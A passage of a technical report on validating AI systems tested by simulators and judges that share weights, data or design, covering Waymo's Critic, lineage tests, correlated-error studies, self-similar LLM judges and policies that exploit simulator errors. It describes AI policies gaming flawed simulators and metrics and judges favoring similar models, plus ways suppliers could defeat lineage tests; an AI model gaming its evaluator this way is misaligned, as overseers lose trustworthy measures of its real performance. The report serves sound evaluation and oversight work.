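In Waymo's cycle of improvement, the Critic flags poor driving in the logs, and Waymo generates better behavior for the same events and trains the Driver on it. Waymo then tests the result in the Simulator, and the Critic verifies the fix. If the shared foundation model represents some situation badly, the Critic may fail to flag it in the logs, so it never enters the cycle. Even if the Critic does flag it, the Simulator may leave out the difficult part and the Critic may approve the run. Waymo wrote in August that without a robust Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", but a Critic built on the same foundation model may have the same blind spot.

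One of Waymo's safeguards is a validation layer in the car that checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's December post calls this layer separate, and its August post calls it independent. Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based, and the foundation model's decoder produces what the December post calls "signals for trajectory validation". It is unclear from the posts which weights the layer uses or where it gets its information about the surroundings. If it relies on the shared encoder to detect objects, it will also miss any pedestrian the encoder misses, however strict its physical checks are.

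Waymo's best answer to the objection is its evidence from outside the simulator. It has driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles and reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. It says it bases deployment decisions on several evaluation methods and expert judgment. It also writes that real driving reveals situations that simulations might "unconsciously smooth over", which comes close to describing a masking defect. The road record is evidence about the Driver, though, and gives little information about the Simulator's accuracy. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations when it announced the World Model. A drone team with a few dozen flights could adopt the same architecture, but it would have no comparable record of real-world operation.

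Other developers also build both the simulator and the system tested in it. Humanoid-robot maker 1X has used its world model, 1XWM, to compare policies and choose among their versions. 1X's *From Video to Action* (2026) describes running 1XWM as the robot's policy. Anyone judging such a policy by a score from 1XWM would have to ask whether the policy and the simulator share weights. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Choromanski and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Google DeepMind's own robot policies in a simulator based on Veo, the company's video generator. The policies and the simulator have different names, so the question there is whether they share training data, captions or teachers. Teslarati reports that Tesla tests new driving models in a neural world simulator, and TTNews reports that the British company Wayve has announced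 a world model for generating driving data.

### When a supplier will not disclose

A buyer has the most leverage before signing the contract. It can then require a completed lineage list for every component, hashes of the weight files, notice of any change of backbone, labeler or teacher, and the right to run parentage tests, on the supplier's own computers if necessary. US defense test manuals also support requests for training data. A supplier that wants to keep its sources secret could give its list to a third party, who would compare it with the simulator developer's list and report only the overlaps. If the supplier still refuses, the team should enter "unknown" and plan the test as though the item were shared.

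If the supplier doesn't help, the next place to look is the model card or data card, where developers describe how they made a model or dataset. A card that lists a backbone is useful evidence, but a card that lists none does not show that the developer started from scratch. Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, has an optional field for a model's parent and does not verify the entries. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found no documented parent for more than 60 per cent of the models there.

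### Testing whether two models share a parent

Researchers have developed tests that examine models for signs of common ancestry, mostly for language models. A tester only needs to know whether two networks are related, not which one came first, and *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats these as separate problems.

*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tried to reconstruct family trees from the weights of ten pretrained image networks and their fine-tuned descendants. The method scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect, for descendants that differed only in training time. When they differed in random seed, learning rate, output layer or optimizer, the score fell to between 0 and 0.09. Each pretrained network still formed a cluster with its own descendants, with an average distance of 325 within clusters and 2,753 between them. A tester could therefore have recognized the families even where the method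 could not recover the tree.

A tester with access to the weights can check whether two networks share a parent, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights little. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights from the same positions in two networks and measures how closely they align. A compressed copy of one language model scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The full tool combines this measure with three others. It picked the correct parent from eight candidates for all 13 models with documented parents, and it flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs as related. With only 13 models, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 80 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence bound.

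The weight test in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also clearly separated three known descendants of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, from seven independently trained models with the same architecture, which all scored below 0.00005. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes models of independent origin, models in the same series (which share an architecture and a training process), and models with a common base. The same-series category is useful for the lineage table because two networks in one series can share data and design without sharing weights.

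These tests can miss shared ancestry. Reordering or rotating the weights can defeat direct comparison, and a determined supplier could retrain the model until little evidence remained. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for a model whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, although its documented parent was among the candidates. A high score can also be inconclusive. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure, so the figure is suspicious, but Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's and no neutral party could settle the dispute.

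If the supplier allows only queries, the tester can compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a set of control models, and counts how often each pair picks the same next word or word fragment. The test reports a parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does. On two benchmarks with more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the reported parents were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parents. If the team thought a shared parent was as likely as not before the test, and the test practically never raised a false alarm, a negative result would still leave a 9 to 17 per cent chance of a shared parent.

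If two models were trained on similar data, a lineage test can wrongly report that one was derived from the other. This is less of a problem when the test is used to look for sources of common-mode errors, because similar training data can also cause them. The test can also miss a real parent if the model derived from it was heavily modified, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test suppliers who try to evade detection.

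Tests that compare weights cannot detect a shared teacher, because distillation leaves no link in the weights. Shi and colleagues instead generate artificial inputs, run them through the student and several candidate teachers, and choose the teacher whose outputs are closest to the student's. With 100 inputs, the method picked the right one of four teachers in 87 to 89 per cent of cases on small images, and the right one of three in 75 to 79 per cent on larger ones. For ten image generators with three candidate teachers, the better version of the method was right every time. It did less well at deciding whether a given model was the teacher, with at most 86 per cent correct. It becomes unreliable when λ is below 0.5, because the student may then resemble its teacher no more than it resembles an unrelated network.

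The drone team cannot use these tests to compare the generator and the detector directly, since one outputs pictures and the other boxes. It has to test each against a list of public backbones and teachers and check whether both match the same one. If the team has the weights, it must first extract the backbone from each component. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) addresses the harder case of a vision service that the tester can only query. It tries to identify the service's pretrained encoder from six candidates, including the widely used CLIP. All of these methods require the true parent to be among the candidates, so they would miss a private backbone that two suppliers had both licensed. They also cannot reliably detect a common labeler or a common test plan, so for those the team depends on documents and the people who wrote them.

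## How strongly shared weights, data and design tie errors together

Almost every row of the list for the netting test has a shared entry, so a team with little time needs to know which rows matter most. Several studies have measured how closely different kinds of sharing tie errors together, though mostly for models that do the same job. The most detailed measurements come from medical imaging, where *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models built on different image encoders do badly on the same images.

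### Eleven encoders and five medical tasks

Choi and colleagues froze the weights of 11 public pretrained encoders, which turn images into numerical features, and trained small readouts on each. A readout is a single layer that uses the features to mark which pixels belong to a structure such as a tumour. Each encoder got four readouts that differed only in their random seed. The five tasks were to outline polyps in the bowel, the left ventricle of the heart, brain tumours, and, in photographs of the retina, the optic disc and the cup inside it.

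Choi and colleagues gave every model a Dice score on every test image. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the area the model marked overlaps with the reference area. They then correlated the scores of each pair of models across the images. A correlation near 1 means that the two models' scores rise and fall together from image to image.

Pairs that shared a checkpoint (a set of saved weights) or came from the same release had average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. All other pairs averaged 0.23 to 0.68. A larger pool of 17 encoders allowed a finer comparison because it contained several families, which are sets of encoders, such as the three sizes of CLIP, that share a name and a general approach but have separate weights.

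| Relation between the two models | Polyps | Left ventricle | Brain tumour | Optic cup | Optic disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same frozen encoder, different readout seeds | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Different checkpoints of one family | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Different families | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Sharing weights raised the correlation by 0.33 to 0.78 over unrelated encoders, while sharing a family raised it by only 0.09 to 0.21. The top row is an extreme case, however, because two small readouts trained on the same frozen features and the same images are nearly copies of each other. A detector and a judge that share a backbone would not be that similar.

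The 11-encoder pool also allows a rough estimate of how strongly a shared teacher ties errors together. It included two sizes of DINOv2, a widely used encoder, both of which learned from the same larger network. Choi and colleagues counted these pairs as "same release" and did not report their correlation separately, but the published averages imply values of about 0.79 on polyps, 0.83 on the ventricle, 0.72 on tumours, 0.51 on the cup and 0.47 on the disc. These are 0.1 to 0.25 above the values for unrelated pairs. The two encoders also share pretraining data and a training recipe, so the teacher may account for only part of the difference.

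A similar architecture alone had a smaller effect. Five of the encoders are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They are about the same size but were pretrained differently. Pairs of them correlated at 0.24 to 0.78, only 0.01 to 0.14 above the average for all unrelated pairs. Architecture can still matter without pretraining. When Choi and colleagues trained two other architectures from random weights, pairs with the same architecture had more similar scores than mixed pairs, by 0.13 on the ventricle and 0.32 on the cup.

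Part of the correlation could arise because some images are hard for every model, an effect Eckhardt and Lee described for programs. To check, Choi and colleagues used half of the encoder families to estimate how hard each image was, removed that estimate from the scores of the other half, and compared the pairs again. The gap between related and unrelated pairs grew on every task and was positive in all 70 ways of splitting the families. Shared difficulty therefore does not explain why models with the same weights fail together.

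Even the unrelated pairs, which serve as the baseline, share several rows of the netting list. All the models learned from the same images and labels for each task and received pictures shrunk to 224 pixels across. Choi and colleagues also say their comparisons cannot separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data, lineage and training method.

### How many models a pool is worth

A tester who runs several detectors or several judges wants to know how much each additional one contributes. Choi and colleagues answer this with an effective size. They first turn the Dice scores into passes and failures. A failure is a score in the lowest third of all scores on the task. Suppose M models have failure indicators (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs of indicators is ρ. The variance of their mean is

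σ²[1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M

If the models failed independently, a pool of size M_eff would have a variance of σ²/M_eff. Setting the two equal gives

M_eff = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

A pool of n models is equivalent to n independent models when ρ = 0 and to a single model when ρ = 1, however large n is. At ρ = 0.5, four models are equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent models.

For pools of four different encoders, the average effective size was 1.56 on polyps, 1.65 on the ventricle, 1.83 on tumours, 2.42 on the cup and 2.92 on the disc. Under the formula, effective size approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as the number of encoders M grows, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. On polyps, the failures of unrelated encoders correlated at about 0.53, so adding more encoders of this kind could never make the pool equivalent to two independent ones.

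Picking one encoder from each of four families did not reliably help. Choi and colleagues chose the encoders on half of the images and measured the effective size on the other half, 200 times for each of seven tasks. The effective size was below 2 in 65 per cent of the 1,400 trials, and in every trial on four of the tasks. It describes the variance of an average, not a literal count, and it depends on the score chosen as the limit for failure.

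That choice matters a lot for military tests, where failures are supposed to be rare. When half of all results counted as failures, related pairs failed together 1.2 to 1.5 times as often as unrelated pairs. The ratio was 1.3 to 2.1 when a third counted as failures, and 1.3 to 2.7 when a quarter did. As in Eckhardt and Lee's example, correlation matters more when failures are rarer. A detector that fails in 5 per cent of conditions is well outside the measured range, and its ratio could be higher still.

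### What fine-tuning changed

Real detectors seldom have a frozen backbone, and fine-tuning might remove whatever the backbone had in common with the simulator. Choi and colleagues tested this by unfreezing the 11 encoders and training them fully on two of the tasks.

On the optic cup, models that started from the same checkpoint or release correlated at 0.87 both when frozen and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between models with different origins from 0.31 to 0.58 or 0.66, depending on the learning rate. Four different encoders had an effective size of 2.42 models on the cup before fine-tuning and about 1.7 afterwards. On polyps, the effective size did not clearly change.

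A larger readout had a similar effect. With a decoder that combined features from several depths of the frozen encoder, the correlation on the cup was 0.81 for related pairs and 0.64 for the others.

Choi and colleagues do not identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that all the fine-tuned models learned from the same 649 photographs with the same labels, and these shaped each network more when training could adjust more of it. Popov and Littlewood's argument about debugging two programs on one set of test cases supports the same expectation. If this explanation is right, the 20 netting photographs that the drone team used for both its generator and its detector deserve more attention than their number suggests.

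Two further comparisons suggest that shared training pipelines and labels also tie errors together. Choi and colleagues trained ten models for the optic cup with nnU-Net, a standard segmentation program that configures itself for each dataset. Models trained on the same portion of the data correlated at 0.83, and models trained on different but overlapping portions correlated at 0.76. Five models from different portions were equivalent to only 1.26 independent models. They also compared two MRSegmentator models with one TotalSegmentator model on abdominal scans. The three together were equivalent to 1.07 independent models on CT and 1.27 on MRI. MRSegmentator's developers had used TotalSegmentator to help produce some of their training labels, which is the kind of link the "automatic labels" row records. But both systems come from the nnU-Net family, so the labels may not be the main reason.

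### Shared data without shared weights

Insurers are interested in the same question because one shared fault could produce claims from many customers at once. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), two of whom work for the reinsurer Munich Re, looked at three kinds of sharing in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*.

On small photographs of everyday objects, the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of simpler networks, decision-tree methods and logistic regression, although all had trained on the same 2,000 pictures. Shared data alone therefore did not tie the errors together strongly, but shared data combined with a common design did. Errors were more widely correlated among language models fine-tuned on financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' common transformer architecture. However, they did not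 control for overlap in the models' pretraining text, which could have the same effect.

To test the effect of shared inputs, Li and colleagues also trained eight models to predict house prices, each without one of the eight input variables. Every pair of models had at least moderately correlated errors, and the correlation was strong when both models kept location and income and lacked only minor variables. By analogy, two drone systems that depend on the same camera would probably miss the same vehicles even if one also had an altimeter.

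Testers would often most like to rely on the third experiment, because it fine-tuned the same pretrained networks for different tasks. Li and colleagues adapted eight image networks to each of four datasets, including satellite pictures, handwritten digits and clothing. Networks with a low average error on one dataset tended to have a low average error on the others. For text, the pattern was weaker when the task was less similar to the rest. This shows that a good backbone tends to work well for several tasks, but not that two models built on it fail in the same conditions. Two detectors can both miss 10 per cent of vehicles without missing the same ones. The experiments were also small, and Li and colleagues deliberately did not optimize the models' accuracy.

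### A new supplier

If a common backbone is the problem, one remedy is to buy the judge or the generator from another company. The largest test of this idea, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the recorded answers of 349 language models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another, Helm. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Counting only those questions prevents two good models from looking related merely because both are usually right.

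When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one time in three if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what made agreement more likely. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, the increase was about 7 points for the same company, 8 for the same architecture and 5 for the same difference in accuracy. On both, accurate models had more similar errors even after the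 analysis controlled for developer.

Some of this overlap in errors could come from the questions. An accurate model gets the easy ones right, so its remaining errors fall on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Two accurate models would pick the same option on those questions. Kim and colleagues mention another possibility, that separately trained networks are coming to represent information in similar ways. Either way, the best judge available to a tester may make the same errors as the best available system.

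A Google model and one from the software company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A team that bought its system from one company and its judge from the other would in practice have had something close to a single model.

Using a model from a second supplier lowers error correlation on average, and Choi and colleagues found the lowest values between unrelated model families. But the benefit ranged from large on the optic disc to small on polyps, and a team could not have predicted its size from the suppliers' names. A team can measure it only by running both models on the same labeled cases.

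### Judges that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. A judge had no answer key and marked another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. Some of the largest overstatements were for models from the judge's own company. The judges understated the accuracy of models better than themselves. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against true answers, since a judge that is reliable for one model may not be for another.

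Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this bias more closely. They start from a quantity called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of questions by chance. If they match on 91 per cent, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues extend this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that the models assign to each option instead of only the final choice.

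Nine language models then judged the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard questions, again without an answer key. For all nine judges, a model's score rose with its similarity to the judge (average correlation 0.84). Part of this is legitimate, because strong models and strong judges are similar in often being right. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, so judges tended to favor the more similar of two equally accurate models. The effect was generally weaker for more capable judges.

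In one example the bias reversed a ranking. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a much larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

These judges relied on their own knowledge, and so does the drone team's learned judge when it looks for vehicles in a generated picture. The simple rule it replaced used the request given to the generator as something like an answer key, so it depended on the generator following the request but could not share the detector's blind spots. Waymo's Critic, which is derived from the same network as the Driver it evaluates, would be worth testing in the way Kim and colleagues recommend.

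### Realism scores

A judge can also rate the scenes instead of the system. To show that generated pictures are realistic, developers commonly report the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Both sets go through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort the photographs of the ImageNet collection into categories. FID takes the 2,048 features that the network computes just before its final answer, and summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features. The distance between the real set (r) and the generated set (g) is

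FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower value means that the two sets look more alike to Inception-v3, which may not be the same as looking more alike to a person or to a vehicle detector.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that FID can improve without any change to individual pictures. ImageNet has no category for people, and for pictures of faces, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where Inception-v3 found objects such as seat belts and bow ties. The researchers generated extra faces and selected a set in which these categories appeared as often as in the real photographs. This selection lowered FID by 11 per cent. The distance fell by 8.5 per cent with features from another ImageNet classifier, and by less than 1 per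 cent with features from CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet.

The same thing can happen by accident. Some image generators learn by trying to fool a second network, the discriminator, which developers can build from an ImageNet classifier. One such generator, FastGAN, matched StyleGAN2 on FID, although people rated FastGAN's pictures as worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute part of its good score to ImageNet features that leaked from the discriminator into the pictures. On their account, FastGAN scored better than it deserved partly because it shared an origin with the score meant to validate it.

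More recent generators have widened the gap between FID scores and how real the images look. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that the best ones now score better on FID than real photographs held back for comparison, yet their pictures remain clearly distinguishable from real ones. It proposes averaging the distance over several networks. In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026), a generator trained to match Inception-style features had a good FID but was the weakest of the comparable generators on nearly every measure that used features from other networks. The paper treats only CLIP as a fully independent check, because the other network, DINOv2, belongs to the same family as one used in training.

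Even if a specialist network replaces Inception-v3, the distance still depends on which network is chosen. In *HistoFID* (2026), a study of microscope images of tissue, the distance for the same comparison varied about thirty-fold across six networks. A drone team that reports a single distance should therefore name the network it used, check whether that network shares weights, training data or design with the generator, and add a second network of different origin. The team would also need real photographs of netted vehicles in the comparison set, because otherwise a generator that leaves out the nets would not score any worse.

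Videos can also score well for the wrong reason. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected world-model videos of robot tasks from more than 100 teams in a public competition. Human raters scored each complete run from 0 to 3, based first on whether it ended in the same success or failure as the real robot's run and then on how faithful the video was. Ma and colleagues then correlated the automatic scores with the human ones.

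Two measures of stable appearance, background consistency and photometric consistency (how stable the texture is), correlated negatively with the human score, at −0.45 and −0.42. This is because a video in which nothing moves scores well on stability but is useless as a test, since it ignores every action the policy takes. The benchmark already penalized near-static videos, but apparently not enough.

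Measures that relied on a vision-language model gave mixed results. The same Qwen model's ratings correlated with human scores at 0.86 for whether the perspective was plausible and 0.84 for whether the robot followed its instruction, but at −0.11 for physical contact between robot and object. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on human ratings. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as the raters 88 per cent of the time and was within one point 99 per cent of the time. So a learned judge can be trustworthy once people have checked it on the task in question, for the specific quality it rates.

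### The missing measurement

Almost all of these figures describe models that do the same task. Choi and colleagues compared segmentation models with each other, and Kim and colleagues compared models answering the same questions. None of these comparisons paired a generator with a detector. A generator's error hides a failure only if it makes the scene easier for the detector, so a correlation of 0.87 between two segmentation models cannot be used as a value for r.

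Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that varied whether a generator and a detector share a backbone and counted the resulting hidden failures.

*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) used matched real and synthetic pictures to test a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network's errors on the two sets were fairly similar for large classes such as road, buildings and sky, but the agreement depended on the class. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested many such networks on pictures generated for unfamiliar conditions, and found that the results were a reliable indicator of how well the networks cope with those conditions in reality. It also tried several generators, and a larger one did much better on fog and on Indian streets. These findings are encouraging for simulated testing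 in general, but neither study sorted its pairs of generator and network by common origin, so both sets of results could contain undetected false passes caused by a shared backbone.

### Ranking the netting list

With that reservation, the measurements suggest an order for the team's list, with the backbone first. The generator's backbone is the detector's with more training, so the two are more like models fine-tuned from one checkpoint than separate members of a family. In the medical study, fine-tuning left such pairs as strongly correlated as before.

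The fine-tuning photographs rank next, because training on the same pictures was the most likely reason that unrelated encoders became more alike. The teacher and the labeler rank in the middle. The two DINOv2 encoders give a rough estimate of the teacher's effect, but the only evidence for the labeler is the abdominal-scan comparison, where the effect of the labels is mixed with that of a shared design. Architecture had a small effect in one comparison and a larger one in another. Resolution is unranked because every encoder in the main comparison received pictures of the same size. The studies also do not measure the effect of the written assumptions.

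The evidence applies almost directly to one pair on the list, the learned judge and the detector. Both find vehicles in pictures, and both have backbones that learned from model T. The team can measure how far their errors coincide by running both on its existing photographs of real netted vehicles, without any new flights. If they miss the same tanks, the team will need to drop the judge, regardless of what it finds about the generator.

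## Policies that exploit the errors of their simulator

A simulator and a policy can come to share errors even if they have no weights or data in common, because developers may have trained the policy inside the simulator or used the simulator to choose among finished policies. Both processes favour policies that score well in the simulator, and a policy can score well either because it is good or because the simulator's errors raise its score. Researchers call the second case model exploitation. It doesn't require intent, since an ordinary search for high scores is enough to produce it.

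### Choosing the best of twenty

Suppose a drone team has 20 control policies, each of which would succeed on 70 per cent of real missions. The simulator's estimate of each policy's success rate is off by a fixed amount, and these errors are normally distributed across policies with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The team picks the policy with the highest simulated score.

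The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the highest simulator score among the 20 policies averages 70 + 1.87 × 5, or about 79 per cent. The policy with that score succeeds 70 per cent of the time in the field. The simulator's scores are accurate on average across the 20 policies, but the score of the one the team will use is about 9 points too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

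Running the winner again in the same simulator with new random seeds doesn't help, because the simulator's error for that policy doesn't change with the seed. The team could instead use a second simulator. If its errors have the same spread as the first simulator's and correlate with them at ρ, the winner's average score there is 70 + ρ × 9.3.

| Policies compared | Winner's score | Retest, errors correlated at 0.8 | Retest, independent errors |
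|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.8% | 74.7% | 70% |
| 20 | 79.3% | 77.5% | 70% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 80.0% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 86.2% | 83.0% | 70% |

A team that saw 79 per cent drop to 77.5 would probably take the second result as confirmation.

Real policies differ in skill, which makes selection worthwhile. If true success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points around a mean of 70 per cent, the highest-scoring of 20 policies scores about 83 per cent on average and has a true success rate of about 77 per cent. That is nearly 7 points better than a random pick, but the score overstates the policy's true success rate by the same amount.

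Selecting policies by their test results inflates those results, even when the tests take place in the real environment. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained policies for a computer game and repeatedly compared them on one fixed set of real games. The policy that looked best won 45 per cent of those games, but only 34 per cent of games that had not been used for any selection.

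The same reasoning applies when the candidates are all the settings that a network's weights can take. Write Ĵ(θ) for the simulated score of the policy with weights θ, and let E average over the accidents that shaped the simulator, such as which flights its developers happened to record. Then

E[max_θ Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max_θ E[Ĵ(θ)]

because the highest score is never below the score of any particular policy. If the simulator is right on average about every policy, the right-hand side is the real performance of the best possible policy. The winning simulated score therefore overstates, on average, what any policy could achieve. Roboticists call this simulation optimization bias.

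### How training finds the errors

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting it act, scoring the result and making well-scored actions more likely. Inside a simulator, the score is Ĵ(θ) = J(θ) + e(θ), where J is real performance and e is the simulator's error about this policy. Each update follows the slope of this sum, so an increase in e counts as much as an equal increase in J. When training converges, the slopes of J and e cancel. Unless both slopes are zero, a small change to the policy that lowers e could still improve its real performance.

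Suppose a drone policy must descend to get a clear view of a vehicle, and its world model was trained mostly on recordings of gentle descents. When the policy dives steeply in one simulated run, the world model generates a sharp, steady picture without the blur that a real dive would cause. The judge scores the run as a success, and the update makes steep dives more likely. The next batch of runs contains more of them, some even steeper, where the recordings are sparser and the world model's errors are larger. These runs also score well, so the next update pushes the policy further toward steep dives.

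The world model may also make errors that lower the policy's score, for example by predicting a crash during a harmless turn. Training then steers the policy away from such turns, and the error stops affecting its score. The policy therefore ends up in situations where the simulator's errors raise its score, even if the errors were balanced at the start.

Random noise does not have this effect. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward noise with an average of zero leaves the expected update unchanged and adds at most some variance, which falls as the number of simulated runs grows. But the missing blur recurs in every steep dive, so more runs only reinforce what the policy has wrongly learned. *Rollback* (2026) gives an example from a curling task, in which the world model moved a stone to the edge of the target and kept it there, although the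 real stone had stopped in the centre. Such errors change the score of an imagined shot, and the policy then trains on that score.

### Scores outside the training data

The loop depends on errors becoming favourable where training data are sparse. Quevedo and colleagues found this pattern in a method later renamed WorldGym, without training any policy in the simulator. They ran a robot policy called OpenVLA in their world model, whose training data included some of the policy's own runs, and compared its scores with those from LIBERO, a conventional simulator of household tasks. The world model underestimated the policy's success rate on all four sets of tasks, giving 0.69, 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16 where LIBERO gave 0.91, 0.72, 0.56 and 0.47.

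They then added random noise to the policy's actions, which took the policy outside the training data. At three noise levels, its success rates were 0.09, 0.06 and 0.00 in LIBERO, but 0.50, 0.28 and 0.12 in the world model.

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the least noisy policy still scored highest in both comparisons, so the ranking held. But combining the comparisons changes the ranking in the world model. If the four sets of tasks count equally, the original policy averages about 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the world model, where the mildly noisy version scores 0.50. A team choosing by the world model would therefore prefer a policy that almost always fails. The gap between 0.42 and 0.50 is within the margin of error, but the true gap is very large.

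Other released models also overestimate success. Ma and colleagues report that the baseline models in their competition often overestimated policy success. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations and executed the altered versions to see which failed. A world model that predicts a success value for each run rated 80 per cent of 484 verified failures as probable successes. Its ratings were no better than chance at separating failures from successes.

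These results are consistent with the view in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them. Optimization moves the policy to actions outside the simulator's training data, so an accurate ranking of the initial policies is little evidence about the policy that training produces.

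### A game in which the real wins collapsed

The problem has been known since the early work on neural world models. Kieto recounts that Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned simulator and saw it exploit the simulator's errors. They countered this by making the simulator noisier, so that exploiting any one precise wrong prediction would work less reliably.

Kieto studied a game where two teams of five characters fight over towers. The policy trained only in a world model, and Kieto tested it in real games after every update. In two training runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates, although one run used a learning rate six times the other's.

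No measurement taken inside the simulator showed the collapse in real wins. During the collapse, simulated reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and no other internal measure had a correlation above 0.37 in absolute value. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins. The simulator penalized the policy for dying and rewarded it too much for collecting experience safely, so the policy was learning to stop fighting.

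On the recorded games it was trained on, the world model predicted about the right number of tower falls. On games played by the trained policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real number. A team that validated the model only on the recordings would have approved it for a policy that no longer behaved like the recorded players.

The simulator's gaps also carried over to the policy. The world model reproduced only 17 per cent of the real stuns, which are attacks that briefly disable an opponent. In real games the policy stunned an opponent before 7 per cent of its kills, compared with 26 per cent for the network supplied with the game. The simulator's defect probably caused this weakness, rather than a common cause such as a shared backbone, because nothing in training rewarded the missing skill. In the terms used for the netted tank, D leads to W, and r rises without any shared weights.

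This is one project by one researcher, and the game is far simpler than a battlefield. But "real" games were easy to run, and Kieto ran about 46,000 of them, enough to see the gap develop, which a drone team with a few dozen flights could not do.

### Walking policies from an audited simulator

The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator used to train policies for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt this simulator and tested the resulting policies in a conventional physics simulation, not on a physical robot.

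In a pilot, a policy trained in the developers' released simulator fell in 10 per cent of test episodes. Policies trained in three rebuilt versions of the simulator fell in every episode, although their predicted returns were higher (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07). Singh had trained the rebuilt versions on the only public recording, 200 seconds of simulated walking without a fall, so they had learned almost nothing about falling and ended at most 0.2 per cent of imagined episodes in a fall. The failed policies also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the developers' own policy did.

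Singh then adapted the released simulator to the physics simulation with a little further training, and trained policies in 18 adapted copies. All 18 copies predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced policies that failed, including the three with the lowest eight-step error. The ranking of the simulators by these short-horizon errors was partly the reverse of their ranking by how well their policies walked.

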